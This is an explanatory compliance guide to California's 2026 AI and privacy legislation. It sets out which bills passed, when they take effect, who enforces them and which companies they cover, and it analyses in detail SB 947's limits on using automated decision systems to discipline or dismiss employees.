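# What California's 2026 AI and privacy laws require of companies

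## What California passed in 2026 and how the laws bind companies

In 2026 the California Legislature passed roughly thirty bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and privacy, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed most of them by September 30. Each bill changes an existing body of law, such as labor, insurance or consumer protection, and applies to companies in that field, instead of forming part of a single AI code. *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) describes this approach as sector-specific. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, lists employers, advertisers, large online platforms, healthcare providers, AI developers, chatbot providers and attorneys among those affected. One company can belong to several of these groups. For example, a hospital chain employs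 people, uses clinical software and may run a customer service chatbot, and a different statute governs each activity.

### From the legislature to the governor

California's legislature works in two-year sessions. For the session that ended in 2026, the *2026 Legislative Calendar* (California Legislature, 2026) lists August 31 as the last day for each house to pass bills and September 30 as the governor's last day to sign or veto them. Both dates come from article IV, section 10 of the state constitution (Justia, *California Constitution*). From September 1 of an even-numbered year, neither house may pass a bill, with a few exceptions such as tax levies, ordinary appropriations and urgency statutes. In *Late-Night Votes and Last-Minute Deals*, a report for the state's association of counties, Sankus (2026) writes that legislators added urgency clauses to a few bills, including a budget bill,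 and finished on September 1.

In California, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law. The state has no "pocket veto", which lets a president kill some bills by leaving them unsigned after Congress adjourns, according to the California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)* in the state's administrative manual. The governor has 12 days to act during most of the session. For bills that pass before September 1 of the session's second year and are still in the governor's hands on that date, the deadline is September 30.

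The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. But the 2025–26 legislature adjourned for good on November 30, so legislators who want to revive a vetoed bill must now introduce a new one. They did this with SB 947, which restricts the use of software in firing and disciplining workers and succeeds SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025.

Legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom 1,160 bills, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026), and a small part of them concerned AI and privacy. Newsom acted on the AI bills in batches: two on AI auditing on September 9, the main bills on children's online safety on September 10, and a large group on work, health care and AI-made content on September 30.

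### Why the counts differ

Published totals for the session differ, mainly because their publishers defined "AI bill" differently. Miller, writing on September 1, counted more than 20 AI bills. A day later, the compliance software vendor Truyo counted eight privacy bills and sixteen AI bills in *24 Bills Later, California’s Message for AI Governance and Privacy Compliance* (2026). The post names only ten of the 24, so readers cannot reconstruct the tally from it. The training company VinciWorks gives the same split in *California’s AI rulebook just got bigger. The world is watching* (2026), attributing it to "one account of the session", and also cites a broader figure of around 30 AI-related bills. It names no publisher for either number.

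The legislative tracking firm MultiState provides the broadest count. The September 4 entry in its *Weekly Updates* (2026) reports that legislators considered 96 AI-related bills and that fewer than half passed both houses. These figures give only a loose upper limit on the number of bills that reached the governor.

Three choices account for much of the spread:

- **Privacy.** A tally of AI bills alone leaves out measures on data brokers and website tracking. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz put seven of its thirteen listed bills under privacy in Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). Two of the seven concern children's use of online services, which another compiler might file under child safety.
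- **Bills with little AI in them.** AB 1331 began as a broad bill on workplace surveillance and ended as a ban on certain surveillance tools in bathrooms. The governor's office still presented it as part of the state's AI framework in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The same announcement includes a law on companies that synthesize genes.
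- **Bills for public bodies.** AB 2656 concerns notice by public employers before they use generative AI for work that union-represented staff perform. A private company can leave it aside, but it counts toward a total of AI bills.

The totals are therefore of little use for compliance, because a company needs the bill numbers and has to check each bill against its own activities.

### Which text binds, and from when

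A bill that has passed both houses goes to the governor as an enrolled bill, which is not yet binding. Once it becomes law, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number, and the chaptered text is the binding version. If the governor's time to act runs out without a signature, the Secretary of State certifies this and then assigns the chapter number, under the provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. The governor sometimes attaches a signing message, as Newsom did for AB 1331 and AB 1883, the second law on workplace surveillance. The message records the governor's views but does not change the law's text.

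The difference matters because many summaries describe earlier versions. The last ordinary day for floor amendments was August 21, and several workplace bills changed substantially near the end of the session. SB 951, on layoffs caused by AI, lost a requirement that public employers report a "technological cessation in hiring", along with the related penalties. A client alert from July could therefore describe a duty that was later removed. Later alerts also contain errors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a generally useful overview, misnumbers the new children's design law, AB 2246, as AB 226. Anyone drafting a policy should work from the chaptered text, or from the code section that the chapter adds or amends. If two new laws amend the same section in conflicting ways, the one with the higher chapter number normally prevails.

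A law can take effect well before anyone has a duty under it. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, a statute from a regular session generally takes effect on the January 1 that follows a 90-day period after enactment. For 2026, the cut-off for enactment was October 2. The bills that Newsom signed in September therefore take effect on January 1, 2027, unless they contain an urgency clause or set another date.

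A law's duties begin on its operative date, which can be later than the date the law takes effect. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405, one of the two audit laws, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bans audits by unregistered persons from that day, two years after the law takes effect. SB 1000, which amends the state's rules on labeling AI-made content, took effect on signing. Even an urgency statute can set a later operative date for a particular section, so a compliance calendar needs a line for each duty, not just each law.

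### Companies outside California, and companies that buy their AI

A company can fall under these laws without having an office in California. The law firm Wiley, in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), predicted wide-ranging effects on "companies doing business in California". The state's general privacy law uses that phrase without defining it. Lawyers often borrow the tax code's definition, under which a company does business in the state if it actively engages in any transaction there for financial gain. An online shop in Texas that regularly sells to Californians should assume it meets this test. Being out of state also protects a company less than it once did from being sued in California. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a Californian to sue an out-of-state payment company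 there over data it had taken from his device.

Some of the new laws depend on something other than whether a company does business in California. For the workplace laws, the natural starting point is where the employee works, and for the chatbot and platform laws, it is where the user is. Size limits also vary, so a small company cannot assume it is exempt. AB 1609, on customer service chatbots, applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while SB 1000 removes a threshold of one million monthly users that had kept smaller AI systems out of the labeling rules.

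A company's duties depend on its role as well as its location. A developer makes an AI system, and a deployer uses it on workers, patients or customers. If a software firm sells a program that recommends treatments and a clinic uses it, the firm is the developer and the clinic is the deployer. SB 503, on bias in clinical software, places duties on both. SB 947 applies to employers, who usually deploy someone else's product. A company that buys a system from a vendor therefore keeps its own duties, although a contract can require the vendor to supply the information the buyer needs. A company that builds a tool and uses it on its own staff has both roles.

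Instead of these two words, some of the statutes call the responsible party an "operator", a "covered platform" or an "employer". Each term has its own definition, which a company should read before deciding that a law does not apply to it.

### The California Consumer Privacy Act

Several of the 2026 bills amend the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law for larger businesses, which the legislature passed in 2018 and voters strengthened in 2020. The CCPA gives California residents, including employees and job applicants, the right to learn what personal information a business holds about them, to have it corrected or deleted, to stop its sale or its sharing for targeted advertising, and to limit the use of sensitive information. It applies to a for-profit company that does business in California and meets any one of three tests: it had gross revenue above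 $26,625,000 in the previous calendar year, including revenue from outside California; it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year; or it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The state adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation in January of odd-numbered years, so the next adjustment is due in January 2027. SB 923 widens the right to deletion. The governor vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of sensitive information.

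### Who enforces the laws

No single regulator oversees AI in California. Different authorities enforce different fields of law, and a company may answer to more than one of them for the same software.

| Enforcer | Field | General powers |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Consumer protection, privacy, children's safety online | Investigates; sues for court orders and civil penalties; writes regulations where a statute allows |
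| California Privacy Protection Agency | The CCPA and data brokers | Writes regulations; audits businesses; imposes fines after a hearing |
| Labor Commissioner | The Labor Code | Inspects workplaces; issues citations; decides wage claims; investigates retaliation |
| Civil Rights Department | Discrimination in employment, housing and services | Takes complaints; investigates; mediates; sues |
| Insurance Commissioner | Insurers, agents and brokers | Examines records; seeks penalties; suspends or revokes licenses |
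| Private plaintiffs | Wherever a statute gives them a right to sue | Seek damages or court orders |

The Attorney General has the broadest enforcement authority and often shares it with district and city attorneys. Under the state's unfair competition law, these prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and breaking another statute can count as a violation. The privacy agency can fine businesses up to $2,663 per violation of the CCPA, or up to $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves the data of a child the business knows is under 16. The total can be large when many people are affected.

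WilmerHale concluded that only SB 1119, on children and companion chatbots (chatbots built to keep up a human-like social relationship), creates a private right of action, and that every other bill leaves enforcement to public authorities. That is a useful guide to new rights to sue, but companies may also face private suits under existing laws. SB 1111 extends the right of publicity to digital replicas, meaning computer-made likenesses or voices of real people, and individuals could already sue under that right. SB 1050, on AI-made performers in advertisements, relies on the existing false advertising law, under which consumers who have lost money can sue. In employment, the Private Attorneys General Act lets workers sue for many Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, so the text of each new labor law needs checking for whether such suits apply. Under the CCPA, individuals can sue only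 over certain data breaches.

### What labor, business and the governor wanted

Unions wanted a person to be responsible for decisions about workers, and they wanted limits on surveillance. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, welcomed that law and three others on layoffs and monitoring as a first step and called for more regulation.

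The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, objecting to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". County governments, which are large employers themselves, similarly complained that early drafts defined automated systems so broadly that they covered routine office tools. Opponents had some success. Late amendments narrowed several bills, and AB 1018, which would have imposed wider compliance duties and an appeals process for automated decisions, died on the Assembly floor. The technology industry was split on auditing. The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it feared California-only rules while national and international standards were still being developed, whereas OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

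Governor Newsom wanted California to lead on AI safety while the White House favored industry self-regulation, but he had been wary of broad bills. In 2024 he vetoed a bill on the most advanced AI models, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether it was used in high-risk settings. The 2026 laws mostly apply to specific settings, such as dismissals, treatment decisions and children's conversations with chatbots. CalMatters noted that Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, gave AI guardrails special attention among the year's bills.

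## Finding which laws apply to a company, and from what date

Ten questions about a company's activities cover all the laws in the package. For each "yes", the company can read the relevant laws and check their definitions to determine whether it has duties under them.

### Questions to ask about the company

1. Does it employ people in California? Employers in any industry should read SB 947 on software used in discipline and dismissal, SB 951 on notices of layoffs caused by AI, and AB 1331 and AB 1883 on workplace surveillance.
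2. Does it run a chatbot? AB 1609 covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. SB 1119 covers companion chatbots that children use.
3. Does it make generative AI, or host content that AI may have made? SB 1000 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. AB 2713 covers large online platforms, meaning social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million unique monthly users.
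4. Does it advertise, or use people's likenesses? SB 1050 concerns synthetic performers in advertisements, and SB 1111 concerns digital replicas of real people.
5. Do children use its products? AB 2246 covers online products that children are likely to access, and AB 1709 covers platforms with features such as autoplay and addictive feeds. AB 2 covers social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue.
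6. Does it treat patients or supply clinical software? SB 503 applies to developers and deployers of clinical decision support systems, and AB 2575 to health care providers that use them.
7. Does it sell insurance? SB 354 applies to insurance licensees.
8. Does it collect or sell personal information? SB 923 applies to businesses under the CCPA, AB 883 to data brokers, and AB 2561 to operating systems and apps with privacy settings. SB 690 limits some lawsuits over website tracking and may help a company that faces one.
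9. Does it audit AI systems, or plan to hire someone who does? AB 1405 and SB 813 set up the state's audit rules.
10. Does it employ lawyers, supply synthetic genes or take part in public proceedings? These activities fall under SB 574, AB 1864 and SB 1159.

A company can be too small for one law but large enough for another. For example, AB 1609 does not apply to a business with $150 million in revenue, but AB 2 does if the business runs a social media platform.

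### Outcome and date for each bill

The table omits AB 2656, which concerns only public employers. "Default" means January 1, 2027, unless the law's text sets a later date for a particular duty. "Unconfirmed" means the bill passed both houses, but a company still needs to look up the governor's decision.

| Bill | Subject | Who is covered | Outcome | Operative date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Automated decisions on discipline and dismissal | Employers | Signed | July 1, 2027 |
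| SB 951 | Notice of layoffs caused by AI | Employers | Signed | Default |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Employers | Signed | Default |
| AB 1883 | Surveillance tools that read emotions or neural data | Employers | Signed | Default |
| AB 1609 | Customer service chatbots | Businesses above $500 million in revenue | Signed | Default |
| SB 1000 | Labeling of AI-made content | Producers of public generative AI systems | Signed | September 30, 2026 |
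| AB 2713 | Provenance data on platforms | Large online platforms | Signed | Default |
| SB 1050 | Synthetic performers in advertisements | Advertisers | Signed | Default |
| SB 1111 | Digital replicas | Anyone who uses a real person's likeness or voice | Signed | Default |
| SB 1119 | Children and companion chatbots | Chatbot operators | Signed | Default |
| SB 867 | Toys containing companion chatbots | Toy makers and sellers | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
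| AB 2246 | Design of online services for children | Businesses whose online products children are likely to access | Signed | Default |
| AB 1709 | Addictive features for users under 16 | Covered platforms | Signed | Default |
| AB 2 | Damages for injuries to children | Social media platforms above $100 million in revenue | Signed | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 503 | Bias in clinical software | Developers and deployers | Signed | Default |
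| AB 2575 | Use of clinical decision support | Health care providers | Signed | Default |
| AB 1979 | AI performing licensed clinical work | Health facilities and provider offices | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy | Providers of therapy services | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| SB 354 | Privacy of insurance customers | Insurance licensees | Signed | July 1, 2028 |
| SB 923 | Wider right to deletion | Businesses under the CCPA | Signed | Default |
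| AB 883 | Faster deletion by data brokers | Data brokers | Signed | Default |
| SB 690 | Limits on website tracking suits | Website and app operators | Signed | Default; reaches some pending claims |
| AB 2561 | Changes to users' privacy settings | Operating systems and apps | Signed | Default |
| AB 1542 | Ban on selling sensitive information | Businesses under the CCPA | Vetoed | None |
| AB 1405 | Register of AI auditors | AI auditors | Signed | Register due by January 1, 2029 |
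| SB 813 | Independent verification organizations | Bodies that assess AI risks | Signed | Default; state must first write rules |
| SB 574 | Generative AI in legal practice | Attorneys and arbitrators | Signed | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1864 | Screening of gene synthesis orders | Equipment makers and gene suppliers | Signed | January 1, 2027; parts from October 13, 2027 |
| SB 1159 | AI in public proceedings | Anyone dealing with a public agency | Signed | January 1, 2027 |
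| AB 2564 | Surveillance pricing | Sellers using personal data to set prices | Failed | None |

SB 1000 is already in force. The Secretary of State chaptered it on September 30, according to CalMatters (2026). It amends the California AI Transparency Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. Generative AI systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt from the act until January 1, 2029. Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices have duties under it from January 1, 2028, according to TechInformed.

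The chaptered version of AB 2 in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) excludes any case that was pending on or before January 1, 2027, and the law expires on January 1, 2035.

The outcomes of three bills in the table, SB 867, SB 903 and AB 1979, need checking. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists them as passed, but Wiley published it on September 4, before the governor had acted on them. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of nine AI bills that unions had backed and vetoed two meant to protect health care workers. The September 30 announcement from the Governor of California describes two new health care laws, whose subjects match AB 2575 and SB 503. Newsom could have signed the other health bills on another day, as he did AB 883, which appears in the Governor of California's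 *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026). Hospitals, therapists and toy makers can check the legislature's website for a chapter number or a veto, as can anyone who finds AB 1798 in a list of the session's bills.

AB 2564 would have regulated surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price. The Senate passed it 22 to 14 on August 31, but the Assembly still had to accept the Senate's amendments, and LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) shows that step as pending. Gizmodo reported that the bill missed the deadline to reach the governor. The next session starts on December 7.

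### Errors in published summaries

KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026) wrongly reported that AB 2564 was going to Newsom. A retailer that relied on the story could have started preparing for a law that does not exist. Wrong bill numbers can also send readers to an unrelated bill. WilmerHale prints "AB 226" for AB 2246, and "AB 1833" is a misprint for AB 1883, the law on workplace surveillance tools.

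Bill trackers can also be out of date. LegiScan's *CA AB2561* (2026), which tracks a bill on privacy settings, ends with the Assembly's final approval on August 26, by 79 votes to none. It doesn't show that Newsom signed the bill, but Technology Law's list, updated on October 14, does.

### Lawyers and arbitrators: SB 574

SB 574 applies to attorneys, with no exception for in-house attorneys. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), they may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. An attorney who uses it for help must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct any errors. The attorney must also disclose the use of AI to the court for every document submitted there, and must consider disclosing it in content aimed at the public. Attorneys may enter confidential, nonpublic or personal identifying information into an AI system only if access to it is limited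 to themselves and people they have authorized who have a duty to keep it confidential. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a court filing. Courts can sanction breaches of the citation rule, generally after allowing 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and a law firm normally shares responsibility with its lawyers. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. If they want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must tell the parties first and, as far as practical, let them comment.

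Legal departments should be careful with guidance on earlier versions of this bill. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* describes a confidentiality rule limited to "public" AI tools and a duty to avoid discriminatory uses of AI. The final law dropped that duty and replaced the confidentiality rule with the access test, which could apply to a paid, company-wide assistant if people outside the authorized group can read what the lawyers enter. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported that lawyers would not necessarily have to disclose their use of AI, which is no longer true for court documents.

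### Gene synthesis suppliers: AB 1864

AB 1864 regulates gene synthesis, the use of chemicals and special equipment to build DNA or RNA sequences. Biosecurity experts have long worried about its misuse, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1864* (2026). The law covers makers of benchtop synthesis equipment and suppliers of synthetic genetic material, including out-of-state companies that sell or deliver to customers in California. Laboratories and drug companies that only buy these products have no duties under it. Covered companies must follow the federal Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, as revised in September 2024, and post a public statement online that they do. The state law turns each "should" in the framework into a requirement, while "encouraged" remains a recommendation. Later federal revisions will not change the California duties unless the legislature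 adopts them. Any part of the framework that was to start only on or after October 13, 2026 has no force under the state law until October 13, 2027. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 per day of violation, depending on severity. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) is reliable, but the page's summary still describes a $1,000 maximum and regulations by the state health department, neither of which is in the final law. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) has the correct penalty.

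### Companies that deal with public agencies: SB 1159

Senator Christopher Cabaldon wrote SB 1159 in response to AI-generated emails to public bodies, some of them sent under the names of real residents. The law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. It also excludes AI systems and robots from the meaning of "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in seven acts, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces. Those acts govern public records, legislative records, the meetings of state bodies, the meetings of local bodies, administrative procedure, environmental review and coastal development. The law therefore affects a company that requests public records, comments on a draft regulation or seeks approval for a building project, although the governor's announcement mentions only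 comments at local government meetings. People may still use AI to help them take part, including through assistive technology, as long as the volume and frequency are close to what an ordinary person would manage. The ban has no penalty of its own. A company that hires a consultant to gather public support should ask how the consultant produces the comments and whether each one represents a real person.

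### Example: an online retailer with 400 employees

Suppose a clothing retailer in Nevada sells only online and has $90 million in annual revenue. Of its 400 employees, 120 work in a California warehouse. Software there ranks them by speed, and supervisors use the ranking when they discipline workers, so the retailer must be ready for SB 947 by July 1, 2027. It should check its cameras and monitoring tools against AB 1331 and AB 1883 before January 1. SB 951 is relevant only if automation leads to a mass layoff, relocation or termination.

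The retailer's website has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. AB 1609 does not apply because the company's revenue is well below $500 million, and SB 1119 does not apply because the chatbot is not a companion chatbot.

The retailer's marketing team uses another company's image generator to create models for its advertisements. SB 1000 covers the generator's producer, not a customer that only makes pictures with it. But if the retailer built its own virtual fitting room that generated images of shoppers in its clothes, and opened it to the public, it would become a producer and have duties immediately, even with only a few hundred users. The retailer also needs to check its advertisements under SB 1050 if an AI-made model features prominently, and under SB 1111 if the model looks like a real person.

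It is less clear whether AB 2246 applies. If the shop sells school clothes and teenagers browse it, the retailer needs to assess whether children are "likely to access" the site. AB 2 is not a concern because the retailer does not run a social media platform. AB 1709 is unlikely to apply to a plain product catalog, but the retailer should reassess this if it adds an endless personalized video feed.

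With $90 million in revenue, the company is above the CCPA threshold, so SB 923 applies. Because it sells only online, it will need a web form or portal for privacy requests as well as an email address. If it has a shopping app with privacy settings, AB 2561 applies too. It could become a data broker under AB 883 if it sold purchased lists of people it has no direct dealings with, but not by selling information about its own customers. AB 2564 failed, so no new pricing law applies to the company's personalized discounts.

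The retailer's one in-house lawyer must follow SB 574. SB 1159 would prohibit the retailer from inventing local supporters for the environmental review of its planned warehouse expansion. It can set aside the laws on health care, insurance and gene synthesis. AB 1405 regulates auditors, so it is relevant only if the retailer hires one. From 2029, the retailer should check that any auditor it hires is on the state register.

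## Using software to discipline or dismiss employees

From July 1, 2027, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, bars California employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss employees. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the result and must tell the employee. Tobey and colleagues note that no other state bans sole reliance on these systems.

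The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes the kind of case the ban is meant to prevent. An employer's system terminated a software developer in California because of an error in its data, then cut off his access to the office and his workstation without human involvement. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the employer corrected the mistake.

### Who and what the law covers

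GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, which adds sections 1520 to 1526.7 to the Labor Code. The summary at the top of that page is unreliable because it mentions a worker-consent rule and a right for workers to sue, neither of which is in the law.

An automated decision system (ADS) is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. It issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access tools, calculators and databases. The law therefore covers a tool that turns a list of absences into a reliability score, even if the vendor doesn't call it AI, but not the plain list itself.

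An employer is anyone who employs a person or controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through someone else. The definition includes public bodies, labor contractors and employers of any size. If a warehouse uses temporary staff, the agency and the warehouse operator may both count as their employers.

The law protects employees, meaning people whom an employer engages, suffers or permits to work, but not job applicants. Earlier versions protected "workers", including independent contractors, and covered "deactivation", or cutting a gig worker off from an app. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show the switch to "employee", which came with the last amendments on August 21. Calling someone a contractor does not by itself exclude them, because the Labor Code generally presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves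 otherwise.

The law has two exemptions. One is for parties to a union contract that clearly waives the law, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management", a term the law does not define. The other is for systems that an employer reasonably needs to comply with federal law or a federal contract on aircraft development, defense, national security or space.

### Relying solely or primarily on software

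SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily". If a system generates a termination letter and human resources sends it without investigating, the employer has relied solely on the system. If a low score is the main reason for a dismissal but a manager checks it first, the employer has probably relied on it primarily. If a supervisor finds a forklift driver asleep and later adds an attendance score to the file, the score is secondary and the employer has no duty to corroborate it or send a notice.

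Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), described the bill as requiring verification whenever software assists in decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. The final text is narrower and requires corroboration only when an employer relies primarily on the software.

Employers should still be cautious in borderline cases because of the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an ADS to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause's opening words refer to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omit termination, apparently through a drafting error. An employer could argue that the burden therefore does not shift in dismissal cases, but the same sentence later mentions termination, so this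 argument would be a weak basis for a compliance policy.

### Steps when an employer relies primarily on an ADS

1. **Corroborate the decision.** The employer must direct a human to check it against the data behind the output or other relevant information. The law gives supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) implies that a reviewer needs to go through all of these, but the statute says only that the information "may include" them.
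2. **Discard output that fails the check.** If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) cites cameras in delivery vans that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. The footage was real, but the resulting score was misleading.
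3. **Give the employee a postuse notice.** This must arrive at the same time as the decision, as a separate document in plain language and in the language the employer normally uses with staff. An email or a link is enough. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an ADS, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also name a human contact for questions about the decision and about the right to a description of the data.
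4. **Describe the data on request.** The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The employer must anonymize information about customers and other employees. The law sets no deadline for the answer and does not require a copy of the data.

Legislators weakened the corroboration rule during the session. In June the bill required an "independent investigation", but the final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. The criticism is fair when the data are wrong. If a clock failed to record a shift, for example, a reviewer who looks only at the clock's data will confirm the error. The law also does not require the reviewer to have any training, seniority or independence from the manager who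 wants the dismissal.

### Uses that the law bans outright

Three bans apply no matter how much the employer relies on the software. An employer may not use an ADS to break labor, safety, employment or civil rights laws, or to prevent compliance with them. It may not use one to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion, disability or pregnancy. It also may not use one to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights".

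Tobey and colleagues call the third ban unique and broadly worded. It could apply if an employer uses software to estimate which employees are likely to join a union and then cuts those employees' hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a product that flags groups or locations as vulnerable to union organizing. The June version said "predict or take adverse action", but "or" was later changed to "and". This suggests that prediction alone does not breach the ban, though it may still break other labor laws. The law does not define "worker", the term used in the ban, so contractors may try to rely on it.

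AB 1883 and AB 1331 limit the monitoring that feeds such systems, and SB 951 covers notices of layoffs caused by AI.

### Enforcement, penalties and records

The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief and file a civil action. Public prosecutors can also sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. In a civil action, the plaintiff can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and attorney's fees. An employer may not dismiss, threaten, demote, suspend or otherwise retaliate against an employee for using rights under the law, filing a complaint or cooperating in an investigation.

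The June 10 version of the bill would have let workers bring their own suits, but that right was removed by the June 23 hearing. The final text does not exclude a claim on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act, so employers should expect plaintiffs' lawyers to attempt such claims.

SB 947 does not require employers to keep records, but they need them because they carry the burden of proof. For each decision, an employer should keep the software's output, the data behind it, the reviewer's name and findings, the evidence consulted and a copy of the notice. Four years is a sensible period, since the state's civil rights regulations already require employers to keep automated-decision system data that long.

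### How SB 947 differs from SB 7

Some web pages wrongly say that Newsom signed SB 7, the 2025 bill with the same nickname. LegiScan lists it as vetoed, with the veto sustained on March 2, 2026. An employer that follows a guide to SB 7 will prepare for several duties that do not exist.

| Subject | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
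| Notice before use | At least 30 days before deployment, and to new workers | None |
| Job applicants | Notice that software helps make hiring decisions | Not covered |
| List of systems in use | Required | Not required |
| Human review | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, or discard the output |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the only or primary input | No limit |
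| Data on request | Copy of the last 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows use of an ADS |

In the veto message, Newsom objected to the limit on customer ratings and to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even the most innocuous tools. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also said the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations "partially covered" some uses of AI by employers. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that he wanted to see how well those regulations worked before approving a new law. McNerney dropped the pre-use notice and the limit on ratings from the new bill.

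### The civil rights and privacy regulations

Two sets of regulations already apply to automated decisions at work, and SB 947 does not replace either. The first is from the Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination. These regulations took effect on October 1, 2025, and generally cover employers with five or more employees. They clarify that an employer can be liable for discrimination that results from an automated decision system, including one that a vendor runs on its behalf. They do not require a special notice or a bias test, but if someone sues, the quality and results of any testing, or the lack of testing, are relevant evidence.

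The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the second set of rules under the CCPA. It applies to employees, applicants and contractors of businesses large enough to be covered by the act. The rules on automated decision-making technology cover software that makes significant decisions without human involvement, such as hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. Companies that already use such software must comply by January 1, 2027. They must notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached its result, and let people opt out. For a dismissal, a company can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision.

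Under the CCPA rules, a decision has human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is stricter than SB 947's. A junior clerk who compares a score with the attendance log but cannot reject the recommendation might satisfy SB 947, but the company would still have to provide the CCPA notice and an opt-out or appeal. A company under both laws should design its review to meet the CCPA test.

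The CCPA regulations also require risk assessments, in which a business weighs the benefits of certain data processing against the risks to people's privacy. A business needs one if it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, or if it systematically observes employees and uses software to infer their performance or reliability, even when a human makes every decision. The business must complete the assessment before the processing starts, or by December 31, 2027 if the processing began before 2026 and continues.

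| Rule | Hiring | Discipline | Dismissal | Notice to the person | When notice is due | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No | Yes | Yes | Postuse notice, if the employer relied primarily on an ADS | With the decision | July 1, 2027 |
| Civil Rights Council regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specific to an ADS | None | October 1, 2025 |
| CCPA rules on automated decisions | Yes | Demotion and suspension | Yes | Preuse notice, if no human is involved as the rules define it | At or before collection of the data | January 1, 2027 |
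| CCPA rules on risk assessments | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | None; the business reports to the privacy agency | First reports by April 1, 2028 | January 1, 2026 |

An employer that follows SB 947's notice rules does not have to give substantially similar notices under other state laws. This exception is of limited use to larger companies because it does not override the CCPA regulations.

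### What the text leaves undefined

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected to undefined standards in SB 947. They also told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill regulated even low-risk uses of software and that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation". SHRM, an association of human resources managers, had complained that "discipline" in SB 7 could include verbal warnings, performance improvement plans, schedule changes and smaller bonuses. The software industry group BSA criticized SB 947 for adding "yet another framework" to the existing rules.

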